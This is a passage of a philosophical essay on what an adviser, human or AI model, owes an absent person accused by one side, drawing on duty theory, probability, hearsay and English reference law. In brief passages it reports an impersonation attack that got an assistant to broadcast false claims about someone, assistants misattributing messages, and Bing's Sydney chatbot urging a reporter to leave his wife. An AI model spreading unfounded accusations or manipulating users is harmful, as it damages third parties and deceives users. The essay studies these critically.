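It would be odd if having a claim required being able to make it both before and after the wrong. A murder victim can never complain of his murder, although he could have demanded beforehand that the killer leave him alone. Tom could hardly have objected in advance to a conversation he knew nothing about, but he may well object afterwards. Nor does Tom's demand need to mention this particular conversation. Nobody thinks passengers need to ask each person who boards to keep off their feet. Tom can have a similar general demand against anybody who might be asked to condemn him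 on one relative's word.

The dead are a harder case because they can no longer address anyone. Feinberg thinks that some of a person's interests survive death and can ground claims that other people press for them. Writing in 1974, he said that we owe it to the Kennedy brothers not to tell damaging lies about them to people who were once their contemporaries, though he thought Julius Caesar too remote for the law to protect. He admits that talk of surviving interests may be a kind of fiction, but says that living people have a real stake in it. He also says that courts rarely treat defamation of the dead as an injury to the dead. Tom's claim does not depend on interests surviving death, because he is alive and can still address others.

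Small children cannot address demands either. Darwall leaves room for duties owed to them and to animals, but he sets both aside to concentrate on duties between people who can hold each other to account. If small children have claims, a person can have a claim without being able to make it. Someone who thinks that having a claim depends on addressing a demand must either deny that small children have claims or allow other people to speak for them.

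### Who can speak for Tom?

Children already bring legal cases through other people, and Feinberg sees no reason why a claim should stop being theirs because somebody else presses it. He describes a range of representatives, from the mere mouthpiece, who passes on instructions as a telephone would, to the expert, such as a trustee or lawyer, who exercises judgement on someone's behalf. The person represented has usually chosen the representative and can overrule or dismiss them. But a court may appoint a lawyer for a defendant who doesn't want one, or for somebody on trial in their absence. Feinberg allows that it may be unwise to let people act for others without their knowledge or consent, but he finds nothing incoherent in it.

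Someone could represent Tom without his knowing about the conversation, but it doesn't follow that anyone in Dana's story does. Feinberg says that anyone can claim that an umbrella is yours, but only you or your representative can claim the umbrella itself. Darwall similarly reserves individual authority for the right-holder, or perhaps for people authorised to act on her behalf.

Tom's mother could do the most to help him, since she knows that the money was a gift. But when she tells the volunteer this, she is like the bystander who says whose umbrella it is. She cannot forgive the volunteer or agree to the message being sent on Tom's behalf. Darwall notes that people close to a victim may have some standing, though not the same as the victim's. The mother's standing could be considerable, because the message also tells the family that she has let her son exploit her.

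A friend who happens to see Dana's screen may say "That's not fair on Tom" without knowing him. The friend speaks with the authority that every member of the moral community has. Darwall says that everyone has the standing to feel blame, but not necessarily to voice it. If Dana has asked what the friend thinks, the friend's standing to voice it is hardly in doubt. Even then, the friend cannot waive any of Tom's claims for him.

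Dana herself could be Tom's mouthpiece. If Tom once told her that she could say what she liked about him, she could report this to the volunteer, who would then have to decide whether to believe her. But she is a poor choice to exercise judgement for him, because she is accusing him. In Feinberg's example, a trustee embezzles money left for the care of an animal, so a different person has to press the animal's claim.

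The volunteer has a conflict of interest too. "What would Tom say about this?" is a good question to ask Dana, and asking it may be part of treating Tom fairly, but it does not make the volunteer his representative. With Tom's authority, the volunteer could waive their own duty to him, like a debtor authorised to forgive the debt. The same problem would arise if an AI company told its assistant to act as the absent party's advocate. A court that appoints a lawyer for an absent defendant at least chooses someone other than the prosecutor, whereas the company would be choosing the adviser whose conduct is in question. Anyone, including the volunteer and the assistant, may point out that the accusation rests on one person's word, but only Tom or someone he has authorised can say that he doesn't mind.

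## Is hearing about someone enough of a relation to owe them anything?

Tom and the volunteer have never met, and neither has ever done anything for the other. Their only connection is a phone call in which Dana said Tom's name. Some philosophers would say this is too little, because they think you can owe something to a particular person only if you already have some relationship with them.

### Promises, friendships and debts of gratitude

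Raz's definition of a right requires only an interest that is reason enough for a duty. In 2011 he seems to have required more for the duties we owe to others. Roth (2020), in *Directed Duty, Practical Intimacy, and Legal Wronging*, quotes him as saying that these duties appear to come from undertakings, relationships and debts of gratitude, and presuppose a personal relationship of some kind. The volunteer has promised Tom nothing, is not his friend or relative, and has received no kindness from him. A published pledge by the advice line to treat absent people fairly would come closest to an undertaking. But Roth thinks a promise binds through the other person's acceptance, and Tom has never heard of the pledge.

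Gilbert (2025), in *Rights and Demands*, asks how one person gains the standing to demand an action from another. She treats your duty to me as the same thing as my standing to demand the action from you. Most theorists, she says, assume instead that a duty to someone is a plain duty with something added, such as that person's interest in it or power to waive it. In her view, the standing comes from joint commitment. Two people who go for a walk together have committed themselves as a pair, so either can rebuke the other for striding ahead. Commuters heading for the same station exit, to use Roth's contrast, have made no such commitment, however well they keep pace, and Tom and the volunteer have even less in common than the commuters do.

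Gilbert's view is less harsh on Tom than it sounds, because she distinguishes demanding from complaining and blaming. Frances Kamm, whom she is replying to, agrees that on many accounts, including Kamm's own, you can have a right to something without having the standing to demand it. So Gilbert can deny that Tom may demand fair treatment and still leave open whether he may complain of unfair treatment.

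Roth doubts that pointing to a relationship explains very much. We would still want to know what about a promise or a friendship creates the duty. And if being friends partly consists in having duties to each other, we can't use friendship to explain those duties.

His own proposal starts from people acting together. If you accept my promise to look in on your elderly parents, Roth says, you then intend that I visit them, and I act on your intention much as I would act on a decision I had made the day before. He calls this practical intimacy. It explains why you can call off the visit and your parents can't, even though they have more to gain from it. But Tom has no intentions about what the volunteer says to Dana, so the volunteer has no intention of Tom's to act on.

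Thompson requires much less, since the common order he looks for can be as wide as a legal system, which people share with millions of others they will never meet. Roth applies Thompson's description of two people in a "peculiar nexus" to promises, but Thompson wrote it about you and Sylvia, who need not know each other. He says there is no limit to the pairs of people who could wrong each other, and Tom and the volunteer can easily be one of those pairs.

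So it is the stricter views, those of Raz in 2011 and Roth, that leave Tom without a claim.

### Duties to strangers

A driver coming up to a blind bend owes care to a pedestrian on the far side, even though she doesn't know whether anyone is there. If she takes the bend too fast and knocks him down, he will say that she owed it to him to slow down, not just that she broke a rule of good driving. Similarly, if you find a wallet in the street, you owe it to the person named on the bank card to hand it in, even if the name is all you know. Neither case involves a promise, a friendship or a debt of gratitude.

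Roth takes such cases seriously because of tort law, the part of private law that lets people sue for injuries. The victim of an assault can claim compensation from an attacker he had never met, and Roth agrees that it matters that the attacker is the one who pays. If the victim instead received a windfall of the same size, and the attacker then had some unrelated bad luck, we might call it poetic justice, but nobody would have righted the wrong.

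Roth still denies that the attacker owed the victim anything before the assault. In his account, everyone has an undirected duty not to injure people, and another to be available to make amends to anyone they have injured. If the victim seeks amends, for instance by suing, the two begin a joint project of reconciliation. The attacker owes the victim compensation only within that project.

On this view, Tom would have no claim while the volunteer was writing the message, but he might get one a year later if he found out and rang to complain. He would be complaining about the message, though, and on Roth's account the volunteer owed him nothing when they wrote it. If Dana deleted the draft and it did no harm, Tom would not get even the later claim, because people owe amends only to those they have harmed.

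One argument against Roth starts from consent. Any stranger can permit you to do things to them that you otherwise may not do, and the legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein takes this to show that you already had a duty to that stranger. Roth replies that the rule could be undirected and contain an exception for people who agree. Roth seems to be right that consent alone doesn't settle the matter. Tom can say "write what you like about me", which is evidence that the volunteer owes him something, but an undirected rule with an exception would explain it too.

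Roth's main worry is that promises and friendships are very different from a duty owed separately to every person alive. Part of the point of special relationships is that we have only a few of them. He allows that Wallace may be right that a moral relation exists between any two people who can affect each other's interests, but he still wants to keep a narrower sense of "directed duty" for people who have dealt with each other.

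Tom needs little more than that concession. He can't expect the volunteer to take his side, or even to ring him, the way a friend could. He needs only the kind of claim the pedestrian has against the driver, and it would be strange to deny the pedestrian that claim because the two had never met.

### Affecting Tom and judging him

The driver owes care to people near the road she is on, but not to pedestrians in another city, because her driving can't hurt them. If the power to affect someone is the missing relation, the volunteer has it, since Dana may send the message. An AI assistant that can take actions may need less help to affect someone. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on assistants whose work draws in people besides the user, describes a case in which somebody impersonated a user and got the assistant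 to broadcast false claims about another person.

The message singles Tom out because it accuses him, and the accusation causes the damage. The power to affect people doesn't single him out any more than interests alone did, since a family row might also spoil a cousin's wedding.

Perhaps, then, the relation comes from judging Tom. A volunteer who agrees that Tom exploits his mother has taken a view of him but not of the cousin. This would also give Tom a complaint even if Dana never acted on the conversation. But people often judge strangers, including footballers, politicians and other drivers. You might owe it to a footballer to be fair about him, but if so, most such duties must be very slight.

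Judging also comes too late to start the relation. If the volunteer owes Tom nothing until they have judged him, the duty can't require them to think before they judge. Roth notices a similar problem with the idea that an injury creates the relationship between attacker and victim, because a duty that begins with the injury can't forbid it. The duty more plausibly begins when Dana asks her question. From then on the volunteer is in a position to judge Tom and to hurt him, like the driver who has reached the bend. The duty matters because of the possible harm, and it is owed to Tom because the judgement would be about him.

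### How Dana's story can be about Tom

All this assumes that the volunteer's judgement would be about Tom. The volunteer wouldn't recognise him in the street, and the most important thing they believe about him is false.

Thompson says that a judgement that one person wrongs another has to pick out two particular people, and he thinks something similar about acting justly. Suppose you turn left at a junction because turning right might kill Sylvia. If you do this out of justice, Sylvia herself makes the difference to what you do, rather than a fear of prosecution or a general horror of wrongdoing. Likewise, a volunteer who asks Dana whether the money was a loan might be thinking of Tom, or only of complaints to the advice line. The volunteer can act out of concern for Tom only if they are able to have him in mind.

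The theory that a name is shorthand for a description makes this look impossible. On that theory, "Tom" might mean, to the volunteer, "the brother who borrowed £4,000 from Dana's mother and will not repay it". Nobody fits that description, because the money was a gift, so the volunteer would be talking about no one.

The philosopher Saul Kripke offered an influential alternative in lectures in 1970. Tom's parents gave him his name, other people picked it up from them, and each new speaker intended to use it for the same person as the speaker they got it from. When Dana says "Tom", the volunteer joins the end of this chain. Many people are called Tom, but this chain leads back to one of them. Even false beliefs passed along the chain are still about him. Someone who has overheard a physicist's name and knows nothing else about him can still ask whether he is alive.

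Dana can refer to Tom without using his name. "My brother" is enough if she has only one. Keith Donnellan argued in 1966 that even a false description can work. If you see a man at a party and ask who the man drinking a martini is, you have asked about him even if his glass contains water. So Dana can say "the man who is fleecing my mother" and mean Tom, even if he isn't fleecing her, and a volunteer who follows what she says will be talking about him too.

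Bertrand Russell thought that we can have someone directly in mind only if we have some acquaintance with them. On his view, the volunteer thinks of Tom only under a description, such as "the man Dana is talking about". But that description fits exactly one person, and that seems enough for the volunteer to owe him something. The finder of the wallet knows its owner only as the person named on the card, and the driver knows even less about the pedestrian. If Tom rang the advice line the next day, the volunteer could truthfully say they had heard about him.

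### Four versions of the story

The volunteer can't follow the chain back to see what is at the other end. There are at least four possibilities.

Tom may be real, and he may have borrowed the money and be refusing to repay it, as Dana says. If so, he can't complain that a message saying this is false. He could complain that the volunteer would have written the same thing about an innocent man, and gave him no more thought than that man would have received. A pedestrian could make a similar complaint about a speeding driver who missed him. Tom's complaint may be fair, but his relatives probably won't have much patience with it.

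In the original story, Tom is real but badly misdescribed. Suppose the description is even less accurate because Dana has confused him with a cousin, Neil, who borrowed £4,000 from her mother and won't repay it. Everything she says is then true of Neil, but she uses Tom's name and the family will take the message to be about Tom, so the volunteer wrongs Tom. The size of the mistake makes his complaint stronger. It would be perverse if an accusation could be so inaccurate that it no longer wronged the person it named.

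Dana may also have rolled two people into one. She might tell the volunteer about "a relative" who took £4,000 from her mother and never pays back what he borrows, when Tom received the £4,000 and Neil is the one who never pays anything back. Nobody did both things, and her story leads back to two men. Whom the volunteer wrongs then depends on how Dana uses the reply:

- If the message names Tom, he gets the blame for Neil's behaviour, and the volunteer wrongs him just as if Dana had misdescribed him.
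- If it names nobody, the relatives will guess. Each man they might reasonably suspect has a complaint, though a weaker one.
- If Dana only wanted advice, and the volunteer tells her to stop trusting this relative, she may turn cold towards both men. Each could object that the volunteer encouraged her to treat him badly because of something the other did.

Finally, Tom may not exist. Dana could be writing a short story, or checking how the advice line responds, or making up a brother because she wants sympathy. If there is no Tom, the volunteer has no duty to him and cannot wrong him by condemning him. They have still shown a bad habit, and may have broken an undirected duty. (A real Tom who happens to have a sister called Dana is not the man in the story. If the message somehow reached his family, though, they would have no way of knowing that.)

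The volunteer hears the same words in all four cases and has to choose a response without knowing which case is real. The driver's policy seems right here too. She slows down for anyone who may be round the bend, and loses a few seconds if the road is empty. Taking care over a man who doesn't exist makes Dana's message slightly duller, but carelessness about a man who does exist harms him. It is enough for the volunteer to think, "If there is such a man, I owe him this."

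A few quick questions would help. Asking "Is this all one person?" would reveal most composites. If Dana says she is writing fiction, the volunteer should usually believe her and let the villain be as bad as she likes, since an adviser who insisted on fairness to fictional characters would be useless to writers. This is different if the supposed fiction is a message to named relatives, ready to send.

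### When Tom's own words come in

Dana could paste in Tom's texts, forward his emails, or give the assistant access to the accounts that hold them, without describing him herself.

Chen and colleagues reviewed 58 studies, 30 of them preprints, and found 118 instances of risk. They call it "information-mediated involvement" when someone who doesn't use the assistant appears in the user's messages, emails or documents. Six of the studies describe it, and it accounts for 8 of the 123 entries in the review's tally of the people involved. Another 15 entries are for people near the assistant who were picked up by its cameras or microphones, or exposed to what it said or did. The other 100 are for people more directly involved, such as those who shared an assistant or exchanged messages through it. Chen and colleagues warn that these counts reflect what researchers have written about, not how often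 anything happens in ordinary use.

According to the review, an assistant with access to someone's messages, calendars and documents can combine scattered details to infer sensitive facts about the people that person knows. It might therefore work out something about Tom that neither he nor Dana told it.

In August 2026 OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT read, search, write and send texts through the Messages app on a Mac, as Gurman reported in *ChatGPT can now control iMessage, raising potential Apple privacy concerns*. At launch, only users of ChatGPT Work and Codex could use it, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT on Mac can now read and respond to Apple iMessages*. The user has to turn it on and grant several permissions, including access to the whole disk. OpenAI says that the plugin runs locally by default, builds no index of the user's messages, and reads them only when a request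 calls for it. But the other people in those conversations don't have to approve anything, as Sataua (2026) points out in *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts*.

The security experts Sataua interviewed disagree about how bad this is. Paul Walsh compares the plugin to spyware. He accepts that people could always screenshot a private text, but he calls that one person breaking another's trust, whereas the plugin lets a third party into the conversation. Dave Richardson of the security company Lookout thinks "spyware" is a little too strong because the user has to opt in, but he also sees a significant risk. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) observe in *Who are you?* that the strongest public objection to one release of this kind was made on behalf of the conversation partners who had never agreed to it.

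Tom's own texts could help him. A long thread under his name makes it much less likely that Dana invented him. It might even contain the truth about the money, if their mother once texted the whole family that Tom needn't pay her back and Dana skimmed past it. But the assistant searches the messages for what Dana asks about, so it may miss their mother's message if Dana asks for examples of Tom being selfish.

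An assistant can also create a composite of different people when the user hasn't. Chen and colleagues report that in conversations with several people, assistants have attributed information to the wrong participant and merged the beliefs of different participants. In those studies, the assistant was present while people talked, but it could make the same mistakes with a family group chat and credit Tom with something Neil wrote.

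None of this creates the kind of relationship Roth requires. Tom wrote to his family, and he has not agreed to anything with the assistant or joined it in anything. The plugin does bring them into closer contact, since an assistant that can send texts could deliver the accusation itself if Dana told it to. The plugin may also give Tom a second complaint, that the assistant read his texts at all, even if it read every one and described him with perfect fairness. That complaint would be against Dana first, because she gave the assistant access.

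## What is owed to a person known only from one side's account?

The volunteer can owe Tom something without having met him, but can't owe him advice that takes the gift into account, because nobody on the call knows about it. Such poor evidence might mean that Tom has no claim at all, or it might only change what he has a claim to.

### Duties when some of the facts are missing

In *On What Matters* (2011), the philosopher Derek Parfit distinguishes what is right given all the facts (fact-relative) from what is right given the evidence (evidence-relative). The volunteer's fact-relative duty is to tell Dana that the money was a gift and that her brother has done nothing wrong, but the volunteer's evidence-relative duty must be something else.

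The right choice given what you know can differ from the right choice given all the facts, even when you know that they differ. Suppose floodwater is heading for ten miners, who are all in one of two shafts, and you can't tell which. If you block the shaft they are in, all ten live, and if you block the other, all ten drown. If you block neither, the water divides and one man drowns. You ought to block neither, although you know that anybody with all the facts would block the miners' shaft.

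"Ask your mother whether it was a loan" is advice of this kind. If Tom had borrowed the money and was refusing to repay it, a fully informed adviser might help Dana say so firmly. If it was a gift, the adviser would tell her to drop the matter. Asking is second best in both cases, but it is the right advice from someone who doesn't know which is true.

Philosophers disagree about which kind of duty matches a claim. Judith Jarvis Thomson (not the Thompson of the Lombards and Schlombards) thought that claims depend on the facts. In her example, a man comes home and flips his light switch as usual, and by a freak chain of events this badly burns his neighbour. Nobody could have foreseen it, but Thomson held that he had infringed the neighbour's claim without being at fault. Michael Zimmerman argues in *Living with Uncertainty* (2008) that our rights against each other depend on the evidence.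 A volunteer who responds properly to the evidence could still infringe Tom's claim by accident on Thomson's view, but not on Zimmerman's.

Neither view lets weak evidence cancel the claim. For Thomson the evidence affects only how much we should blame the volunteer, and for Zimmerman it determines what Tom has a claim to. Cancelling the claim would also be perverse, because an adviser could condemn someone more freely the less they knew about him, and could escape the duty by asking no questions.

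The volunteer has to choose what to say during the call, so the evidence-relative duty is the useful one. It can only require things the volunteer can do without knowing all the facts, such as asking a question or leaving a word out. How much restraint it requires depends on how much Dana's story proves.

### How far should one story move an adviser?

Suppose the volunteer knows that Tom received £4,000 from his mother, and thinks there is a 0.5 probability that he owes it back. Suppose also that Dana would tell this story with probability 0.9 if he does owe it and 0.6 if he doesn't. These numbers are illustrative. If Tom doesn't owe the money, Dana could still tell the story without lying, because she may have heard "lend" when their mother said "give", or she may be thinking of an earlier loan.

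Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, gives the chance that Tom owes the money once Dana has told her story:

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.45 ÷ 0.75 = 0.6

In 500 of 1,000 hypothetical families like Dana's, the brother owes the money, and 450 of the sisters call the advice line. In the other 500 he owes nothing, and 300 of the sisters call. If the advice line helped all 750 callers accuse their brothers, it would help accuse 300 who owe nothing.

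Someone might complain that these numbers favour Tom. Other assumptions do give other answers:

| Chance before the call | Dana tells the story if he owes the money | Dana tells the story if he doesn't | Chance after the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.50 |

In the last row, Dana's story is no evidence, because she would tell it just as readily if it were false. The volunteer doesn't know which row applies, but can often get a better idea by asking Dana how she knows the money was a loan. The third row is about right if she saw the two of them agree on a repayment date, and the first is closer if she has always assumed it was a loan.

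If Dana tells the story again, more angrily, the chance that Tom owes the money barely changes, because she would do that whether he owed it or not. Evidence from elsewhere can change it a lot. Suppose she finds a bank transfer labelled "loan", and the probability of such a label is 0.8 if the money was a loan and 0.1 if it wasn't. The chance that Tom owes the money then rises from 0.6 to about 0.92. Suppose instead that she asks her mother, who says it was a gift, and the probability of her mother saying so is 0.05 if Tom owed the money and 0.8 if he didn't. The chance then falls from 0.6 to about 0.09.

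These figures concern the debt, but the message says Tom exploits his mother. A man can owe his mother money without exploiting her, perhaps because he has lost his job or because she told him to take his time. If only half the brothers who owe money in such circumstances are exploiting anyone, the chance that the message is true is 0.3, so it is more likely false than true, even though the volunteer has good reason to think Tom probably owes the money.

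### The hearsay rule and the right to be heard

The hearsay rule restricts how courts can use a statement made outside court as proof that what it says is true. The person who made the statement may have seen badly, remembered wrongly, lied or been misunderstood, and the other side can't expose this by questioning someone who isn't there. The rule protects a party's chance to test the evidence against them and helps keep the court from relying on untested evidence.

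The rule has many exceptions. Since the Civil Evidence Act 1995, civil courts in England have generally admitted hearsay and then considered how much weight to give it. Under the Act, a judge may consider whether anyone involved had a motive to misrepresent the facts, and whether it would have been reasonable to call the original speaker as a witness. The volunteer should treat Dana's story in much the same way, as some evidence about Tom but not enough to conclude that he did anything wrong.

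Only part of Dana's story would be hearsay in the legal sense. If she had watched Tom take cash from their mother's purse, she could describe that in court. "Mum told me it was a loan" would be hearsay if she offered it as proof of the loan. The volunteer can question Dana, as a court could. The bigger problem is that nobody can question her on Tom's behalf or hear his answer.

The right to be heard fills that gap in court. Before deciding against someone, a court must make sure they know the case against them and have a fair chance to answer it. This makes mistakes less likely, because the accused often knows something that nobody else does. Tom would only need to say "It was a gift". People who turn out to be guilty have this right too, even if their answers change nothing, because deciding against a person without listening treats their side as if it didn't count.

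One objection is that these rules bind judges but not advisers. A judge can order Tom to pay and can summon witnesses to find out whether he should, while a volunteer on an advice line can do neither. And if friends had to hear both sides before sympathising, they would rarely be able to sympathise with anyone.

An accusation can do serious damage outside court, as *McKie v Swindon College* (High Court, 2011) shows. Robert McKie, an art historian, left Swindon College in 2002 with an excellent reference. Six years later he took a job at the University of Bath that required visits to the college. The college's head of human resources, who had never worked with him, emailed the university that McKie could not come onto the college's premises because of "very real safeguarding concerns" and problems with staff. The university soon dismissed him.

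The judge found no evidence to support the email. McKie's personnel file contained no complaints. The head of human resources said he had relied on two colleagues, but one had never worked with McKie at Swindon and the other denied having mentioned safeguarding. The judge called this "hearsay upon hearsay". The university had given McKie no proper time to answer, and the judge criticised it for not inquiring further.

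So an adviser's verdict can lead to action against someone, and the reason for hearing Tom still applies even though the adviser isn't a judge. That doesn't mean the volunteer must hold a hearing. The college could have checked its own file and telephoned McKie, but the volunteer can't ring Tom without breaking Dana's trust. Unlike a judge, who has to decide the case, the volunteer can help Dana without deciding whether Tom is guilty. An adviser who can't hear both sides should usually help in this way.

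### What the law requires of a job reference

In English law, a former employer who writes a reference is a closer parallel to the volunteer than the judge is, because the employer also describes an absent person to somebody who may act on the description. The leading case is *Spring (A.P.) v Guardian Assurance Plc and Others* (1994), decided by the House of Lords. Mr Spring had sold insurance for Guardian Assurance. When he tried to sell policies for another company, Guardian sent a reference that quoted his former superior as saying he was "a man of little or no integrity" and could not be regarded as honest. The new company turned him down, and so did two others that received the same reference.

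Four of the five judges held that an employer who gives a reference owes the former employee a duty to take reasonable care over it. Earlier law had mainly protected people who asked for information and lost money by relying on it. The majority held that Spring was owed the duty as the subject of the reference, even though he hadn't asked for the reference or relied on it.

The trial judge found that the employee who compiled Spring's reference had not been negligent. She had accurately stated what her sources told her and had never claimed to know Spring's character herself. The judge did find two of her sources careless. They sincerely believed that Spring was dishonest, but they hadn't investigated properly, and an investigation would have shown that he had been incompetent, not dishonest. Similarly, a volunteer who helps Dana write "I don't think Tom has paid Mum back" is reporting Dana's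 belief, while one who supplies "Tom exploits Mum" goes further and helps to make the accusation.

The Court of Appeal's *Cox v Sun Alliance Life Ltd* (2001) explains what reasonable care involves. While Mr Cox worked for an insurance company, one of its agents claimed to have paid Cox's wife £1,000 by cheque. Mr Jones, a personnel manager, wrote this down as a "bribe", which seems to have been his own word. Cox admitted that his wife had received £250. Nobody at the company ever put a charge of dishonesty to Cox, who left after a dispute. But Jones later gave Cox's new employer the impression that the company had investigated him thoroughly for corruption, and Cox lost that job too.

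Cox explained at the trial that a dying friend had asked for help in selling his business, and that the £250 was for work Cox's wife had done on its accounts. The judges saw no reason to think the payment improper. Like the gift to Tom, the payment looked bad only to people who didn't know what it was for.

The Court of Appeal held that an employer giving a reference must take reasonable care to make it fair as well as accurate. Lord Justice Mummery said that the company should have confined its criticisms to matters it had reasonably investigated and had reasonable grounds to believe. When a second company asked about Cox's honesty, Jones answered only that Cox had resigned while his conduct was under investigation. This was true but unfair in context, because it suggested that the investigation concerned his honesty and had caused him to resign.

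The duty is limited. The company didn't have to finish investigating Cox after he had left, and a reference need not include every relevant fact. These limits help to answer the worry that a duty to the absent person would frighten advisers into saying nothing useful. Lord Lowry considered a similar worry in Spring's case, that employers would stop giving frank references. He thought this was only a possibility, whereas a careless reference would probably, and often certainly, damage the person it described.

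The parallel is limited, partly because the volunteer has no special knowledge of Tom. According to lawprof.co's notes on *Spring v Guardian Assurance*, Lord Goff based the employer's responsibility on its special knowledge of a former employee. In McKie's case, the judge held that the college had itself created the necessary relationship by choosing to send the email, but the college was at least claiming to draw on its own experience of him. These cases also concern lost earnings, and Tom has lost none. They show that a duty to the subject of a report can be workable, but not that the volunteer owes Tom anything in law.

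### What Tom can reasonably expect

The most basic claim Tom might make is that nobody should declare him guilty on one person's account. The evidence supports this claim well. At 0.6, the volunteer shouldn't say that Tom owes the money, let alone that he exploits anyone. Dana loses little if the volunteer respects this claim, because the volunteer can still say, "If he borrowed it and won't discuss paying it back, I can see why you're angry." That sentence doesn't accuse her of lying, and it allows for her being sincere but mistaken, as she in fact was.

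Tom also seems to have a claim that the adviser consider other explanations, since otherwise an adviser could satisfy the basic claim just by putting "if" in front of everything. But the volunteer only has to consider the obvious possibilities, which are that the money was a gift, that Tom has already repaid it, or that he and his mother have agreed on a later date. The volunteer doesn't always have to mention them. If Dana only wants to know how to stay calm at a family lunch, the volunteer can just keep them in mind. If she wants to accuse Tom in writing, the volunteer should ask whether the money might have been a gift, because the message depends on the answer.

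Tom can also object to action out of proportion to the evidence. Suppose that accusing him before the family would do four times as much damage if he were innocent as it would do good if he were guilty. On those assumptions, sending the message makes sense only if the chance that he is guilty is above 0.8. A polite question to their mother does almost no damage if he is innocent, so it needs very little evidence. A claim isn't simply the result of a calculation like this, but the calculation shows why the same story can justify asking a question without justifying an accusation. (Someone reporting abuse may need to act on thinner evidence, because waiting can be dangerous.)

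Dana might ask whether her brother is a narcissist. American psychiatrists have a rule about a similar question. In 1964 the magazine *Fact* asked thousands of them about the presidential candidate Barry Goldwater, and more than a thousand declared him psychologically unfit for office without examining him. The American Psychiatric Association later made it unethical for its members to offer a professional opinion on a public figure whom they have not examined and who has not authorised them to speak.

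That rule doesn't apply to Tom, who isn't a public figure, or to the volunteer, who isn't a psychiatrist. But the volunteer has even less evidence than the psychiatrists had, since they could at least listen to Goldwater's speeches. A diagnosis is also a much broader judgment than the story about the loan. It describes what Tom is like in general, so Dana may start to see his later kindnesses as manipulation. He therefore has a good claim not to be diagnosed from a distance. The volunteer can still explain what "narcissist" means and talk about what Dana says he did. Dana may need help describing behaviour that is hurting her, and the volunteer can give that help without diagnosing Tom.

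Confidences raise a different problem, because the information may be true. Suppose Tom once told Dana in private that he had gambling debts, and she repeats this to the volunteer. Dana is the one who has broken his trust, but people who receive a secret can take on duties of their own. English law can bind someone who knows that information reached them in breach of confidence, even if they promised nothing. Morally, the volunteer can use the information to advise Dana, but shouldn't put it into a message to the family for effect or repeat it to the next caller. An assistant with a memory has more chances to break this duty. If Dana's mother uses the same account, a question about household bills could lead it to reveal Tom's debts. Tom's claim is only that the secret should go no further than advising Dana requires.

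None of this entitles Tom to an advocate, who would look for the best case for him and press it. The volunteer is there to help Dana and needs only to avoid treating Tom's guilt as settled. Tom isn't entitled to equal time either, or to a kind word for every criticism she makes. If she says he shouted at her, the volunteer doesn't have to suggest he was probably tired.

Dana can seek advice about her own family without his permission, even if he would hate the idea. If such conversations required permission, people would have to ask those who mistreat them before seeking help. He also cannot insist that the volunteer investigate the loan or tell him about the call.

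### Can a belief wrong him?

Suppose the volunteer says only fair things about Tom but privately decides that he is a parasite. If that belief wrongs him, it is a case of doxastic wronging, which means wronging someone by what one believes about them. Rima Basu and Mark Schroeder defend the idea in *Doxastic Wronging* (2019). In their example, a man with a drinking problem has been sober for eight months. He goes to a reception and is proud of not drinking, but a guest spills wine on his sleeve. When he gets home, his wife smells it, and he can see that she thinks he has started drinking again. It seems natural for him to feel wronged by what she thinks, before she has said or done anything.

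On their account, a belief can wrong someone by its content alone. This wrong is separate from any harm the belief may lead to and any carelessness that may have produced it. If they are right, Tom has a claim beyond those in the previous list, since he could object to a verdict that the volunteer never expressed.

One objection is that the wife has some evidence, and it would be odd if morality forbade her to believe what it supports. Basu and Schroeder reply that moral considerations can affect how much evidence a belief needs, so a belief that would wrong someone if mistaken needs more. The wife should therefore have waited for more evidence, and a belief that met this higher standard would not wrong her husband.

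The volunteer may not need this theory in Tom's case. Even by ordinary standards, a chance of 0.6 is too low to believe outright that he owes the money, and 0.3 is far too low to believe that he exploits his mother. The theory would matter more if Dana found the bank transfer labelled "loan". The chance that Tom owed the money would then be 0.92, and an ordinary person might well believe that he did. Basu and Schroeder could still ask whether such a damaging belief needed further support.

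Other philosophers deny that a belief can wrong anyone. In *There Is No Such Thing as Doxastic Wrongdoing*, David Enoch and Levi Spectre take this view while accepting that people take offence at beliefs and apologise for them. A critic can say instead that the wife may have been too quick to suspect her husband, let her suspicion show, or trusted him less than a marriage calls for. Critics can also point out that we don't choose our beliefs in the way we choose what to say. A defender can answer that we don't choose our resentments either, and people sometimes have good reason to complain about those.

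The example is persuasive largely because the two people are married. The husband cares what his wife thinks of him and has earned some of her trust. Tom is a stranger to the advice-line volunteer. If the volunteer briefly thinks badly of him and does nothing about it, his complaint is weak at best. Dana's belief matters more to him. If beliefs can wrong people, hers may wrong him even though she is sincere, and an adviser who strengthens it has contributed to that wrong.

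Doxastic wronging requires a belief, and philosophers disagree about whether language models have any. Tom's main claims are to have other explanations considered and not to face disproportionate action. These don't depend on whether the adviser has beliefs, because they concern how it arrives at a reply and what the reply does. A volunteer who thinks Dana is probably mistaken might still write the harsh message to get her off the phone. Tom would then have at least as much to complain about as if the volunteer had believed the accusation. An assistant without beliefs can produce the same message, though showing that the assistant itself could owe Tom anything takes further argument.

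### When the accusation starts with the assistant

Krueger and Osler (2025), in *AI Gossip*, argue that chatbots can gossip even though they aren't conscious and don't wish to hurt anybody. They define gossip as a speaker telling a hearer something about an absent person that goes beyond common knowledge and typically concerns the breach of a norm. Their main example is Kevin Roose, a technology reporter at the *New York Times*. In 2023 he published an account of a long conversation with the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine Bing. The chatbot called itself Sydney, declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft then restricted it.

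Friends and readers later sent Roose screenshots of other chatbots' answers to questions about him. An answer from Google's Gemini referred to his "focus on sensationalism". One from Meta's Llama 3 accused him of manipulating Sydney and ended with "I hate Kevin Roose". These models had no connection with Bing. According to Krueger and Osler, they probably gave these answers because their training data included online discussion of the Sydney episode.

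They go further and call this gossip between bots, because as far as they know no human being had made these particular accusations. That part is hard to establish. Roose's article went viral, and it would be difficult to rule out that somebody, somewhere, had called it sensational. The unfairness to Roose doesn't depend on it, though. The chatbots gave people damaging judgements of him without proof, and an employer who looked him up might have believed them. (Chatbots have also invented crimes for real people, some of whom have sued or threatened to.)

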